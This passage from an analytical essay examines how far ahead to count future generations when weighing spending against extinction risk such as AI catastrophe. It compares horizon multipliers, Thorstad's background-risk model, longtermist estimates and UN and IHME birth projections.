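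Uncertainty about the size of later generations doesn't necessarily reduce the expected number of people. If the high and low assumptions each have a 50% chance of being right, the seventh generation is on average about 1.7 times as large as the present one, because the high assumption dominates the average. Someone who reasons with expected values therefore can't leave out the seventh generation just because its size is hard to predict. They need a further claim, such as that humanity will probably have died out by then, or that lives in 2200 are as likely to be bad as good.

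In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) agrees that forecasts are weak but draws the opposite conclusion. Kent, a physicist, thinks the many unknowns make a detailed analysis of humanity's future pointless, so he gives a very crude estimate for the next billion years. He sees no good reason to prefer an unknown contemporary to an unknown successor, and he points out that the UK's guidelines on nuclear waste already require that people at any time in the future be protected at least as well as people alive now.

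A horizon is easier to defend if the analyst treats the result as a minimum. On this approach, people born after year 100 may matter just as much as anyone else, but the analyst leaves them out because a sceptical official would reject any figure for them. If a measure is worth its price counting only the first 100 years of births, adding later generations can only strengthen the case, as long as their lives would be good on balance. If it fails, the analyst knows only that the first 100 years aren't enough to justify it.

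Shulman and Thornley's case for their package works the same way with an even smaller count, since Americans already alive are enough to justify the cost. Extending the count to 100 years raises the minimum but makes it less secure, because an official who doesn't accept that preventing births is bad will reject the whole increase, however good the population forecasts are.

### What existing calculations have counted

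Posner and Jones both count a limited number of future people, Posner by doubling the stake and Jones by tripling it. Neither result depends on a fixed number of years, but both are consistent with a horizon of about a century.

To see why, take the constant population again, with everyone living to 100. Over a century, as many people are born as were alive at the start, so the number of lives doubles, as in Posner. But those alive at the start have on average half their lives left, while the newborns have their whole lives ahead of them. The newborns therefore add twice as many life-years as those already alive have left, and the total triples, as in Jones. The two multipliers differ because Posner counts lives and Jones counts life-years, not because of their time horizons.

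Shulman and Thornley's main calculation covers a much shorter period. It counts children born in the decade before the disaster but nobody whose birth the disaster would prevent, which gives a multiplier of 1.25.

Kent's paper on particle accelerators contains no limited horizon, but it is useful because he calculates both extremes. He was responding to the safety case for the Brookhaven accelerator that Posner also discussed. One group of physicists had used the observed rate of supernovae to argue that the chance of the accelerator destroying the Earth was below 2 in 100 million over ten years, and they described this as safe. Kent multiplied the bound by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He doubted that anyone would have authorised an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. (The figure is an upper bound, and Kent stresses that the real risk may be zero.)

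To set an acceptable level of risk, Kent borrowed a British standard for nuclear waste. The operator of a disposal site has to keep reducing the risk to the people most exposed until it is below one in a million a year. Kent assumes a typical accident would kill about five people, so the standard tolerates about five expected deaths per million years. Extinction would have 6 billion potential victims, so the same standard implies that its annual risk should be well below 10⁻¹⁵, or one in a million billion.

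That bound counts only people alive today. To include future people, Kent supposes that the Earth will hold 10 billion people at any time for another billion years, each living for 100 years. This comes to 10¹⁷ lives, about 10 million times as many as before, and the bound falls to 10⁻²² a year.

The same assumptions can be used to calculate the stakes for the horizons that Kent skipped. Ten billion people who each live for 100 years need 100 million births a year to replace them. Counting 50 years of births therefore multiplies the number of lives at stake by 1.5, 100 years by 2 and 200 years by 3. A 200-year horizon lowers the bound from 10⁻¹⁵ to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, while counting a billion years of births lowers it by a factor of 10 million. Even a one-in-a-million annual chance of an AI catastrophe would be a billion times above the bound for the present generation alone, so adding the next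 few generations wouldn't change the conclusion.

| Calculation | Danger | Future people in the count | Stake relative to the living alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley | AI, pandemics and nuclear war | Americans born in the decade before the disaster | 1.25 |
| Posner | Accelerators and asteroids | As many people as are alive now | 2 |
| Jones | AI | One generation as large as the present one | 3 |
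| Kent | Accelerators | Everyone for a billion years | About 10 million |

Only Jones's calculation is about AI alone. The apparent error in his spending levels doesn't affect his multiplier of 3, which other calculations can use.

Tonn (2009), in *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, instead starts from three obligations to future generations, which he calls fairness, unfinished business and maintaining options. He uses each to estimate the acceptable risk of extinction, and every estimate is at or below 10⁻²⁰. That is at least 100,000 times stricter than Kent's bound for the present generation, a far larger difference than a multiplier of 2 to 4 could explain.

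Tonn and Tonn (2025), in *Medicine, Futures, and the Prevention of Human Extinction*, extend this concern to doctors. They compare the reasons for obligations to future generations with doctors' reasons for helping patients confront death, and argue that many clinicians already express values that support preventing extinction.

Kent's and Tonn's thresholds set the level of risk that people should tolerate. They aren't break-even probabilities, which are calculated by dividing the cost of a safety measure by its benefit. Kent concedes that critics are partly right that his method ignores what society gains by taking a risk. A government deciding whether to spend $10 trillion on AI safety can't rely only on a rule under which almost any risk of extinction is unacceptable, because it also needs to know how much the spending would reduce the risk.

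### Why stop at year 100?

A 100-year horizon counts a child born in year 99 but not a child born in year 101, although the two might be siblings and nothing about them explains the difference.

The same objection applies to counting only the present generation, which amounts to a horizon of zero. This view counts a baby born the day before the decision but not one born the day after. *“Future generations” are already here* (2012), a blog post, argues that generations overlap too much for any coherent line to separate current from future ones. Many children alive at the time of writing will still be alive in 2100, and by then the people around them can expect to live well into the 22nd century. One reader replied that he felt justified in worrying about events up to 2100, and mentioned his living grandmother and his daughter. That is a reasonable way for one person to choose a horizon, but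 someone with a younger daughter would choose a later one.

If the reason for a horizon is that ties weaken or forecasts get worse, the weight of future people should decline gradually. If the number of births is constant, giving each year's births 1% less weight than the previous year's, forever, adds about as much to the stake as counting the first 100 years of births in full and none after that. A decline of 2% a year corresponds to a 50-year horizon, and 0.5% to a 200-year one. At 1%, a child born in year 99 has a weight of 37% and one born in year 101 has 36%.

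A gradual decline removes the arbitrary treatment of the two children and hardly changes the break-even probability, so a sharp cutoff can be a reasonable shorthand for a danger in the near future. An analyst who uses a gradual decline still has to defend its rate, and choosing between 0.5% and 2% matters as much as choosing between cutoffs of 200 years and 50.

The 100-year horizon works less well as a shorthand when the danger is decades away. If a catastrophe would happen in year 80, the horizon includes only 20 years of prevented births. If the weight given to births instead declines by 1% a year, all the births prevented from year 80 onward count as much as about 45 years of births at full weight.

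### What happens as the horizon moves

A 100-year horizon ends in 2126 for a government that decides in 2026, and in 2176 for one that decides in 2076. People born in 2150 therefore don't count in the first decision but count fully in the second, only because it is made 50 years later.

This can reverse a decision. For example, suppose a measure with the baseline cost of $10 trillion would remove 10% of the risk of a catastrophe that might happen at the end of 2076. Suppose also that the population stays at 8.3 billion and births each year equal 1% of it. In 2026, the government counts everyone the catastrophe would kill and 50 years of prevented births, so the multiplier is 1.5 and the break-even probability is 0.8%. In 2076, it counts 100 years of prevented births, and the break-even probability falls to 0.6%. If the real probability is 0.7%, the government rejects the measure in 2026 and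 regrets that decision in 2076, when the measure may cost more or no longer be possible.

Fixing the end date at 2126 would prevent the reversal but create a worse problem. A government in 2120 would count only six more years of births, and in 2127 it would count none. Neither love of one's grandchildren nor the limits of forecasting could explain such a cutoff.

Both justifications imply that the horizon should move. People in 2076 will have their own grandchildren to care about, and they will know much more than we do about life in 2150. A weather forecaster can likewise look ten days ahead every day without being inconsistent. But the government in 2026 can already predict which people its successors will count. If it leaves those people out because it can't foresee how they will live, it is waiting for better information, which makes sense only if the decision can wait too.

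A steady annual decline avoids one form of the problem, because the relative weight of any two birth years stays the same. Under ordinary attitudes, the relative weight shifts as the years approach. To the median respondents in Cropper's surveys, one life saved in 50 years was worth about four saved in 100 years. If people in 50 years have the same attitudes, they will think one life saved immediately is worth 11 saved 50 years later. Using the public's weights would therefore replace one kind of reversal with another.

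The reversals are less serious for an analyst who treats the horizon as a minimum, because they go in only one direction. If the catastrophe, the measure and its price stay the same, moving the horizon forward only adds people to the count. As long as those people's lives would be good on balance, a later government with the same 100-year horizon might regret that its predecessor rejected a measure, but would have no reason to regret one that had passed the test.

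## The view that no cutoff is justified, and the reply that the future may be short

Counting everyone who will ever live removes the problem of where to stop. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley defend this on the grounds that all the consequences of our actions matter, and that how much they matter doesn't depend on when they happen. The claim is older than longtermism. In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson names Henry Sidgwick, Frank Ramsey and Derek Parfit among the philosophers who defended impartiality between people who live at different times.

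David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts the moral claim for the sake of argument but disputes the arithmetic. If the risk of extinction is as high as many longtermists think, and stays that high, most of the people they count will never be born. A calculation with no cutoff then gives a similar result to one that stops after a century or two.

### Parfit's two wars

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) compares peace with two wars, one that kills 99% of the world's population and one that kills everybody. Parfit thought the second war would be many times worse, since the survivors of the first could rebuild over several centuries.

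Counting deaths doesn't support Parfit's view that extinction would be much worse than a war that kills 99% of people. With 8.3 billion people alive, extinction kills only 83 million more people than the war, which makes it about 1% worse. A 100-year horizon hardly changes the comparison, because 83 million survivors can't have many children in a century. Extinction is still about 1% worse if they only replace themselves, and roughly 5% worse if their numbers grow by 2% a year. Anyone who agrees with Parfit therefore needs either a horizon that extends well past the recovery or a reason that doesn't depend on the number of lives. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) mentions some reasons of the second kind: extinction would end every nation, culture and family, and leave humanity's projects unfinished forever.

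### How many people a cutoff leaves out

Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, used the example of asteroid impacts to argue that preventing even a very unlikely extinction could have a high expected value, because the benefit includes all future human lives. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, estimated how many lives that could be. If one billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, each for 100 years, there will be 10¹⁶ lives. Reducing the risk of losing them by one-millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. Bostrom calls these assumptions conservative because they leave out space settlement and software minds.

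Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, argue that effects on the far future are the most important feature of many decisions. They define the far future as starting about 100 years after the decision, so a 100-year cutoff would exclude it. Their main estimate is that the expected number of future beings is at least 10²⁴, which depends on small probabilities of enormous civilisations in space. They also use a "restricted" estimate of 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion, for readers who give space settlement and digital minds no chance. It assumes 10 billion lives per century for a million years, a duration based on how long mammalian species last.

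On the restricted estimate, the next 100 years contain 10 billion of the 100 trillion future lives, or 0.01%. The table shows how counting the other 99.99% changes the baseline measure's break-even probability.

| Who counts | Future lives | Multiplier | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present generation only | None | 1 | 1.2% |
| 100-year horizon | 10 billion | 2.2 | 0.55% |
| No cutoff, restricted estimate | 10¹⁴ | 12,000 | 1 in 1 million |
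| No cutoff, main estimate | 10²⁴ | 120 trillion | 1 in 10¹⁶ |

Greaves and MacAskill also give an example about AI. They assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of an AI-driven catastrophe as bad as extinction, and they think $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. The spending would then cut the risk by 0.001 percentage points. On the restricted estimate, this saves a billion lives in expectation, at $1 each, whereas bed nets against malaria save a life for about $4,000.

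A 100-year horizon reverses that comparison. If only the present generation and the next 10 billion people count, the same $1 billion saves about 183,000 lives, or about $5,500 a life. Counting only the present generation raises the cost to about $12,000 a life. But Greaves and MacAskill chose 0.1% to be very cautious, and they report that experts tend to say 1% to 10%. At 1%, the cost per present life falls to $1,200, and AI safety saves lives for less than bed nets do even if no future people count. They concede that there is no hard quantitative evidence of how much the spending would achieve.

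On this view, uncertainty about the distant future doesn't justify the cutoff, because the largest possibilities dominate the average, as they do with birth rates. A 50% chance that nobody will live in the future only halves the expected number of people. But a 1% chance that the future will instead hold a trillion people per century for 100 million years multiplies the restricted estimate by 100.

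Another doubt is that the effects of most actions fade. A forum post, *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, points out that the measurable effects of health and development programmes disappear within years or decades, and argues that much the same is probably true of measures against extinction. It supports the research group Rethink Priorities' use of a cost-effectiveness model that counts no benefits from such measures after the year 3023, about a thousand years away. Greaves and MacAskill reply that extinction is different because it is permanent, since humanity is very unlikely to evolve again. This is a good reply to the analogy with health programmes, but the benefit of preventing extinction can still fade if something else is likely to cause it later.

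### Thorstad's model

*High risk, low reward* develops this possibility using a simple model that Thorstad takes from Ord. In this model, each century that humanity survives has the same value, V. Each century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing of value happens after extinction.

Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

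V(1 − r) + V(1 − r)² + V(1 − r)³ + … = V(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth four centuries of human life. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose that a measure removes a fraction f of this century's risk and has no effect on later centuries. It raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r. Surviving the century secures its value V as well as the expected value of everything after it, V(1 − r)/r, and these add up to V/r. The measure is therefore worth

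f × r × V/r = fV

The risk r cancels out, so halving a risk of 20% is worth as much as halving a risk of 2%. When the risk is higher, the measure removes more danger, but there is less future to save. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only V, the value of one century.

If reductions are measured in percentage points, high risk lowers the value of action even further. Cutting the risk from 20% to 19% is worth 5% of V, while cutting it from 2% to 1% is worth 50% of V. People who want more spending on extinction risk usually stress how high the risk is. Thorstad reaches the surprising conclusion that, in this model, doing so weakens the part of their case that rests on the distant future.

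In this model, the first century accounts in expectation for a share r of the future's total value, so a 100-year horizon is a better approximation when the risk r is higher. If the risk is 20% per century, that horizon captures a fifth of the value that a calculation without a cutoff would count. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies the same reasoning to Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, which falls from 100 trillion future lives to 40 billion at a risk of 20% per century.

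Suppose that 8.3 billion people, as many as are alive now, are born in each century that humanity survives. Let r be the risk per century that remains after the measure has averted an AI catastrophe. The multiplier with no cutoff is 1 + (1 − r)/r, or 1/r.

| Risk of extinction per century | Share of expected births in the first 100 years | Multiplier with no cutoff | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
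| 20% | 20% | 5 | 0.24% |
| 5% | 5% | 20 | 0.06% |
| 1% | 1% | 100 | 0.012% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.0012% |

A person who rejects any cutoff gets a multiplier close to the 2 and 3 that horizons of 100 and 200 years give without background risk if they expect a 20% risk in every century, but not if they expect a 1% risk.

A measure can be worth far more than its cost even under Thorstad's limit of one century's value. At the baseline's $1 million per life, a century of 8.3 billion lives is worth $8,300 trillion, so a measure that removes 10% of the risk is worth $830 trillion, or 83 times its cost. If AI were the only danger and returned every century with the same probability, the measure would be worth its cost however small that probability was, because a smaller risk would mean a longer future to protect. Someone with a 100-year horizon can't use this argument, because the horizon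 excludes that long future. Thorstad argues only that preventing extinction lacks *astronomical* value. He allows that it may still be quite valuable, and that benefits to people alive today may be enough to justify some measures.

### Small reductions that are really large

Thorstad's second paper explains how high estimates can depend on very demanding assumptions that are easy to miss. Bostrom's reduction of one-millionth of one percentage point is more demanding than it sounds because it applies to the risk over a billion years. For humanity to have a 1-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to stay below about 2 in a million in each of ten million centuries. That is about 100,000 times lower than a 20% risk. People today may be able to reduce the risk in this century and perhaps the next few, but they have little control over the risk a million years from now.

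Thorstad then reworks a published estimate for biosecurity. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that cuts the risk of biological extinction by 1%, and assumed that without extinction 10 billion people would be alive at any time over the next million years. One of their three models of the risk gives a cost of $18 to $50 per life-year. That figure leaves out everything else that might kill humanity in that time. If the total risk is 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If, in addition, the programme lowers biological risk only in the present century, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000.

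The corrected programme costs $35,000 to $100,000 per life-year, far more than the roughly $100 that Thorstad estimates for the best global health charities. A rich government could still find it worthwhile, since one of Shulman and Thornley's calculations values a healthy life-year at $100,000. Another of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's models gives a corrected cost of up to $3.1 million, which almost any government would reject. The range of $35,000 to $100,000 assumes a risk of 20% per century. At 1%, it falls to $1,800 to $5,000.

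### Will the risk stay high?

Many people who think extinction is likely this century also think the danger will pass. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilisation has the technology to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control it. If humanity gets through this period and the risk then becomes very low, the future could be extremely long, and helping humanity survive this century would be worth far more than V.

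A table in *High risk, low reward* gives the value of removing 10% of this century's risk, measured in centuries of human life. The assumed risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period. If it stayed at 20% forever, the value would be 0.1 centuries.

| Length of dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
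| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The length of the dangerous period matters because humanity has to survive all of it. Suppose someone has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend, but will have a long and happy life if they survive. They have good reason to spend heavily on getting through the weekend. If the same daily risk lasts for a year, they will almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time left.

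Thorstad finds the usual arguments for a short dangerous period unconvincing. Ord, for example, hopes that humanity will become wiser and more united. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so preventing extinction would become at most twenty times as important to one of them if it acted for the whole world instead of for its own citizens. The risk would have to fall by much more than a factor of twenty.

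Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts natural risks at 1 in 10,000 per century, compared with 1 in 6 for all risks together. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could stop a superintelligent machine that had taken control of Earth.

He takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should move more workers and research into safety until the risk approaches zero. But in Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from consumption, whereas the danger from AI comes from new technology. The result also assumes that societies divide their resources optimally, when each country would rather leave safety work to others.

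Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI itself could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. He says the question is too difficult to address in the paper. That is understandable, but it leaves a large gap for anyone applying his result to AI, because the outcome that an AI safety measure makes more likely could itself lower later risks.

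Even without such help, the risk may fall if AI threatens extinction only once. Ord's total of 1 in 6 includes his 10% for AI. If the risks are independent, the others add up to about 7.4%. If humanity survives the arrival of advanced AI and then faces only that 7.4% in each century, the multiplier with no cutoff is 13.5, compared with 6 if the full 1-in-6 risk recurs. The break-even probability is then 0.09% instead of 0.2%.

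A small chance that the risk will eventually fall can account for most of the value of reducing it now. Suppose someone gives a 99% probability to a permanent risk of 20% per century and a 1% probability to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01% per century. Removing 10% of this century's risk is then worth 1.7 centuries of life on average, 17 times as much as if the risk were certain to stay at 20%. Even if the probability of safety is only 0.1%, the value is more than doubled. Thorstad's objections give reasons to doubt that the danger will pass, but they would have to make us nearly certain that it won't for a calculation with no cutoff to give a value close to that of one covering about a century.

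The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper relies on the same kind of small probability. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of lasting another billion years, with at least 10 billion lives per century, the expected number of future lives is at least 10¹⁴. With a permanent risk of 20% per century, the chance of lasting that long is effectively zero. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether 0.1% is a modest allowance for the possibility that the risk won't stay that high, or is far too optimistic.

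### Will the population grow or shrink?

The limit of one century's value also assumes that later centuries are worth no more than this one. They could be worth more if the population grows or people live longer and better lives. Thorstad calculates the effect for several rates of growth. At a 20% risk per century, removing 10% of this century's risk is worth 0.1 times the value of this century with no growth, 0.5 times if the value of a century rises in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, 4.5 times if it rises with the square of that number, and 60.5 times if it rises with the cube. At a 2% risk, the three figures with growth become 5, 495 and about 73,500, so growth raises the value of reducing risk most when the risk is already low.

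Steady percentage growth can overturn the result. If each century is worth 25% more than the last, growth exactly offsets a 20% risk per century and the expected value of the future becomes infinite. That requires growth of only 0.22% a year. Thorstad replies that no such growth can continue forever. If income per person kept growing at 2.1% a year, it would pass $10¹⁰⁰ within 110 centuries, and a person a million times richer than someone else isn't a million times better off. He is right that growth can't continue forever, but a few centuries of it would still raise the value of the future above the simple model's figure.

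Space settlement offers another route to growth. The philosopher Christian Tarsney modelled a civilisation that starts spreading through space in a thousand years, at a tenth of the speed of light. In one comparison, spending $1 million on survival does more good than spending it on global health if the later risk of extinction is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad then assumes that each new colony takes a thousand years to fill up before its people move on to the next star, five light-years away, which lowers the threshold to about 0.15% per century.

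Population forecasts for Earth suggest the opposite. Worldwide, women have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than 5 in 1965, and the figure is still falling. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if it settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if no catastrophe occurs. Their most optimistic case, 1.8 children, gives about 30 billion. Counting all of these people gives a multiplier of 3.4 to 4.6 and a break-even probability of about 0.26% to 0.35%. If the population shrinks, a calculation with no cutoff can therefore give a result close to that of one covering about a century, even without any background risk.

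Birth rates could recover, since groups that have many children might make up a growing share of the population, or technology might make raising children easier. Thorstad answers that birth rates are falling quickly even in the groups where they are highest, and that washing machines and fertility treatment haven't stopped the decline. But demographers can't rule out a reversal several centuries from now, and a small chance of a much larger population would again account for most of the average. Digital minds could also multiply without human parents, which is one reason Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is so much higher than their restricted one.

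### Background risk within the next 100 years

Background risk also affects calculations that stop after a century, though much less. A child due to be born in year 80 adds to the stake only if nothing else has ended humanity by then. To allow for this, an analyst multiplies each year's expected births by the probability that humanity survives until that year.

Suppose 12.3 billion people would be born over the next 100 years, roughly in line with population projections, and that births are spread evenly at 123 million a year. With a background risk of 0.2% a year, humanity has an 82% chance of surviving the century, so expected births in the last year are about 101 million. Over the whole century, expected births fall by about 9.5%, from 12.3 billion to 11.1 billion. The multiplier drops from 2.48 to 2.34, and the break-even probability rises from 0.49% to 0.52%.

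The effect is larger over longer periods. At the same annual risk and with a constant number of births per year, it reduces expected births by about 5% over 50 years and about 18% over 200 years.

The 0.2% annual risk should include only dangers that would remain if the measure averted the AI catastrophe. It adds up to 18% over a century, which is close to Ord's figure for all risks including AI, so it is probably too high. If we instead use the 7.4% that remains when AI is left out of Ord's estimate, the number of births falls only from 12.3 billion to about 11.8 billion.

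## How many people the next 50, 100 and 200 years would add

The multipliers so far mostly come from round numbers, such as a constant population whose members all live to 100. Population statistics give better ones. INED's *All countries*, a set of tables from the French demographic institute, gives the United Nations' projection for 2026 as 16 births per 1,000 people. If the number of births never changed, each year would add 1.6% of today's population to the count. The multiplier would be 1.8 over 50 years and 2.6 over 100 years.

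Most demographers expect the number of births to fall, though. That would barely change the 50-year figure, but it would reduce the 100-year figure to about 2.4 on the UN's main projection and further on others. The 200-year figure depends on how many children people will want in the 22nd century.

In the sums below, the catastrophe happens at the end of 2026 and prevents every birth from 2027 onwards. The sums leave out background risk, which would reduce births over the next century by only a few percent.

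### Why births matter and population size doesn't

The United Nations (2024) expects about 7.5 billion births between 2027 and 2084, and extinction at the start of that period would prevent all of them. The UN expects the world's population to grow by only about 2 billion, to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, because it also expects about 5.5 billion deaths in the same period. Most of the people who die will be people who are alive now and already in the count.

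Population size also gives the wrong count of new people when a country is shrinking. *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026), a press release from the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, reports that China's population fell by 3.4 million in 2025. China still had 5.6 births per 1,000 people that year, or nearly 8 million babies, and a catastrophe at the start of the year would have prevented almost all of those births. A count of births includes each new person exactly once, whether or not the population is growing.

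### How demographers project births

Most population forecasts use the cohort-component method. Demographers divide the population by sex and age, usually into five-year groups called cohorts, and move every cohort forward one step at a time. Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term population projections*, describe the steps they used for 236 countries and areas:

1. Apply death rates to each cohort, and move the survivors into the next age group.
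2. Multiply the number of women in each age group by the birth rate at that age, and add up the results.
3. Divide the babies into girls and boys, and place them in the youngest age group.
4. Repeat for the next five years.

For example, suppose there are 300 million women aged 25 to 29 and each has 0.12 babies a year on average. Together they have 36 million babies a year, or 180 million over the five-year step. The women who survive then move into the 30 to 34 group, which has a different birth rate. The girls among those 180 million babies start having children about 20 years later, so a fall in births today causes a second fall a generation from now.

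A national projection must also add immigrants and subtract emigrants. For the whole world the two cancel out, apart from small effects on birth and death rates. Spears and colleagues found that ignoring migration changed the UN's projection for 2100 by only about 0.12%.

The uncertain input is fertility, usually expressed as the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years at current birth rates. Demographers traditionally expressed this uncertainty by publishing low, medium and high projections. The UN added probabilities to its projections in July 2014 (Alkema, Gerland and colleagues, *The United Nations Probabilistic Population Projections*).

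### The UN's main projection

As of September 2026, the 2024 edition of the UN's *World Population Prospects* is the newest available, although Wood Mackenzie had expected a new one that July. Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2024) lists the 2024 edition's births for every year to 2100 in the medium variant, the UN's main projection. The table compares the total births with a present generation of 8.3 billion.

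| Horizon | Years of birth counted | Births | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 2027–2051 | 3.4 billion | 1.4 |
| 50 years | 2027–2076 | 6.5 billion | 1.8 |
| 75 years | 2027–2101 | 9.4 billion | 2.1 |
| 100 years | 2027–2126 | 12.0 billion | 2.4 |
| 200 years | 2027–2226 | 16 to 28 billion | 2.9 to 4.3 |

The UN's projections stop in 2100, when it expects 110 million births a year, falling by about 0.4% annually. The 100-year total is based on the assumption that births keep falling at that rate until 2126. If they stayed at 110 million a year instead, the total would rise only to 12.2 billion. The 200-year row comes from several scenarios for the period after 2100, explained below.

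In the UN projection, births rise from 132.5 million in 2026 to 135.7 million in 2041, and don't fall below 130 million until 2055. Women have fewer children each, but there are more women of childbearing age, because birth rates were higher when they were born. Demographers call this population momentum. Population Matters' *Reproductive Rights and the UN’s 2024 Population Projections* (2024) quotes the UN's estimate that momentum accounts for 79% of the population growth expected through 2054, or about 1.4 billion people.

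Population momentum makes the first few decades of births fairly predictable. Nearly all the women who will give birth before 2045 are already alive, so forecasters only have to guess how many children those women will have. For a 2100 forecast, they also have to guess how many potential mothers there will be.

### Lower projections

The UN now expects 700 million fewer people in 2100 than it did a decade earlier. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the probability that the world's population will peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% ten years before.

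Births since then suggest another downward revision is due. China had 5.6 births per 1,000 people in 2025, below the 6.2 in the UN's medium variant but above the 4.7 in its low variant. The Turkish newspaper article *Doğum oranında Hindistan Çin'e fark attı*, from Sözcü, points out a similar gap in Turkey. The UN projects about 1,046,000 Turkish births for 2026, but Turkey registered only 895,374 in 2025.

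Lower birth rates could greatly reduce the number of people added. *Fertility, mortality, migration, and population scenarios for 195 countries and territories* describes an older UN method in which alternative scenarios differed from the main one by half a child per woman in every country. Wood Mackenzie reports that in the UN's low-birth-rate scenario, the population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and falls to 7.0 billion by 2100.

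We can estimate births in the low variant from its population. In 2100 it has 3.2 billion fewer people than the medium variant, solely because fewer people are born. A few more would have been born and died before 2100, so the low variant probably has about 3.4 billion fewer births, leaving about 5.9 billion between 2027 and 2100, an average of 80 million a year. If births start near 120 million a year and fall in a straight line, they have to reach about 40 million by 2100 to produce this average. The total is then about 4.7 billion over 50 years and 7 billion over 100.

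The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, also expects fewer births than the UN does. *Global fertility in 204 countries and territories, 1950–2021, with forecasts to 2100* (Bhattacharjee, Schumacher and colleagues, 2024) estimates that there were 129 million births in 2021, compared with the UN's 133 million. It forecasts a fertility rate of 1.83 children per woman in 2050 and 1.59 in 2100.

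These fertility rates allow a rough estimate of future births. Mothers are about 30 years older than their babies, so births in 2050 roughly equal births around 2020 multiplied by the fertility rate and divided by the replacement rate of about 2.1, which gives 112 million. Repeating the calculation gives about 75 million births in 2100. Joining these points with straight lines gives totals of 5.5 billion births over 50 years and 9.2 billion over 100.

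| Projection | Births in 50 years | Multiplier | Births in 100 years | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN medium variant | 6.5 billion | 1.8 | 12.0 billion | 2.4 |
| IHME fertility rates (rough estimate) | 5.5 billion | 1.7 | 9.2 billion | 2.1 |
| UN low variant (rough estimate) | 4.7 billion | 1.6 | 7 billion | 1.8 |

The UN and IHME disagree mainly about countries where fertility is already low. In its 2020 forecast, the IHME group criticises the UN for assuming that fertility in all of these countries will recover to about 1.75 children per woman. It says the UN based this on a model that excluded countries where fertility had stayed low, such as Thailand, South Korea, Canada and Greece. IHME is a rival forecaster and was criticising an earlier UN edition, but leaving out the countries that didn't recover would make a recovery look more likely than it is.

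The Wittgenstein Centre, a demographic institute in Vienna, combines statistical models with expert opinion. According to the same IHME forecast, it assumed that fertility in low-fertility countries would converge to 1.75, about as high as the UN's long-run assumption, but only in 2200. For a break-even calculation with a 100-year horizon, the slower convergence matters more than the long-run level, because a recovery that finishes in 2200 comes too late to add many births before 2126.

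The most pessimistic recent forecast comes from the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who expect the world population to peak at 9 billion in 2056, according to the Chinese news report *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平* (红星新闻, 2026). They think world fertility may already have fallen below the replacement rate in 2026. They analysed data since 1950 and found that the underlying fertility trend was still downward in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of lasting stabilisation in any of them.

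Their peak is close to the one in the UN's low variant, which Wood Mackenzie considers more extreme than the next UN revision is likely to be. If their projection is right, the 100-year multiplier is probably nearer 1.8 than 2.4. The UN's medium variant is still a reasonable starting point because it is the standard reference, but the recent errors have mostly been overestimates, so 2.4 belongs in the upper part of the range.

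### After 2100

Few demographers make projections beyond 2100. Those who do must decide whether fertility will recover, since a population keeps shrinking if its fertility stays below replacement.

In 2004 the UN published projections to 2300. Inter-American Dialogue's *World Population to 2300* summarises the medium scenario, in which fertility eventually settles at around two children per woman and the population is about 9 billion in 2300. *Dimensions of global population projections* notes that all the UN's long-term fertility assumptions were very close to the replacement level. The projections are therefore of little use for estimating future population if people continue to have 1.5 children each.

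Spears and colleagues model such futures by following the UN's 2022 projection until 2100, then letting fertility in every country move towards a chosen level by 3% every five years. That level is 1.66 children per woman in one scenario (the American rate in 2020) and 1.2 in another (the current average for East Asia). They stress that these scenarios are not predictions, but note that none of the 27 countries where completed family size had fallen below 1.9 children had returned to 2.

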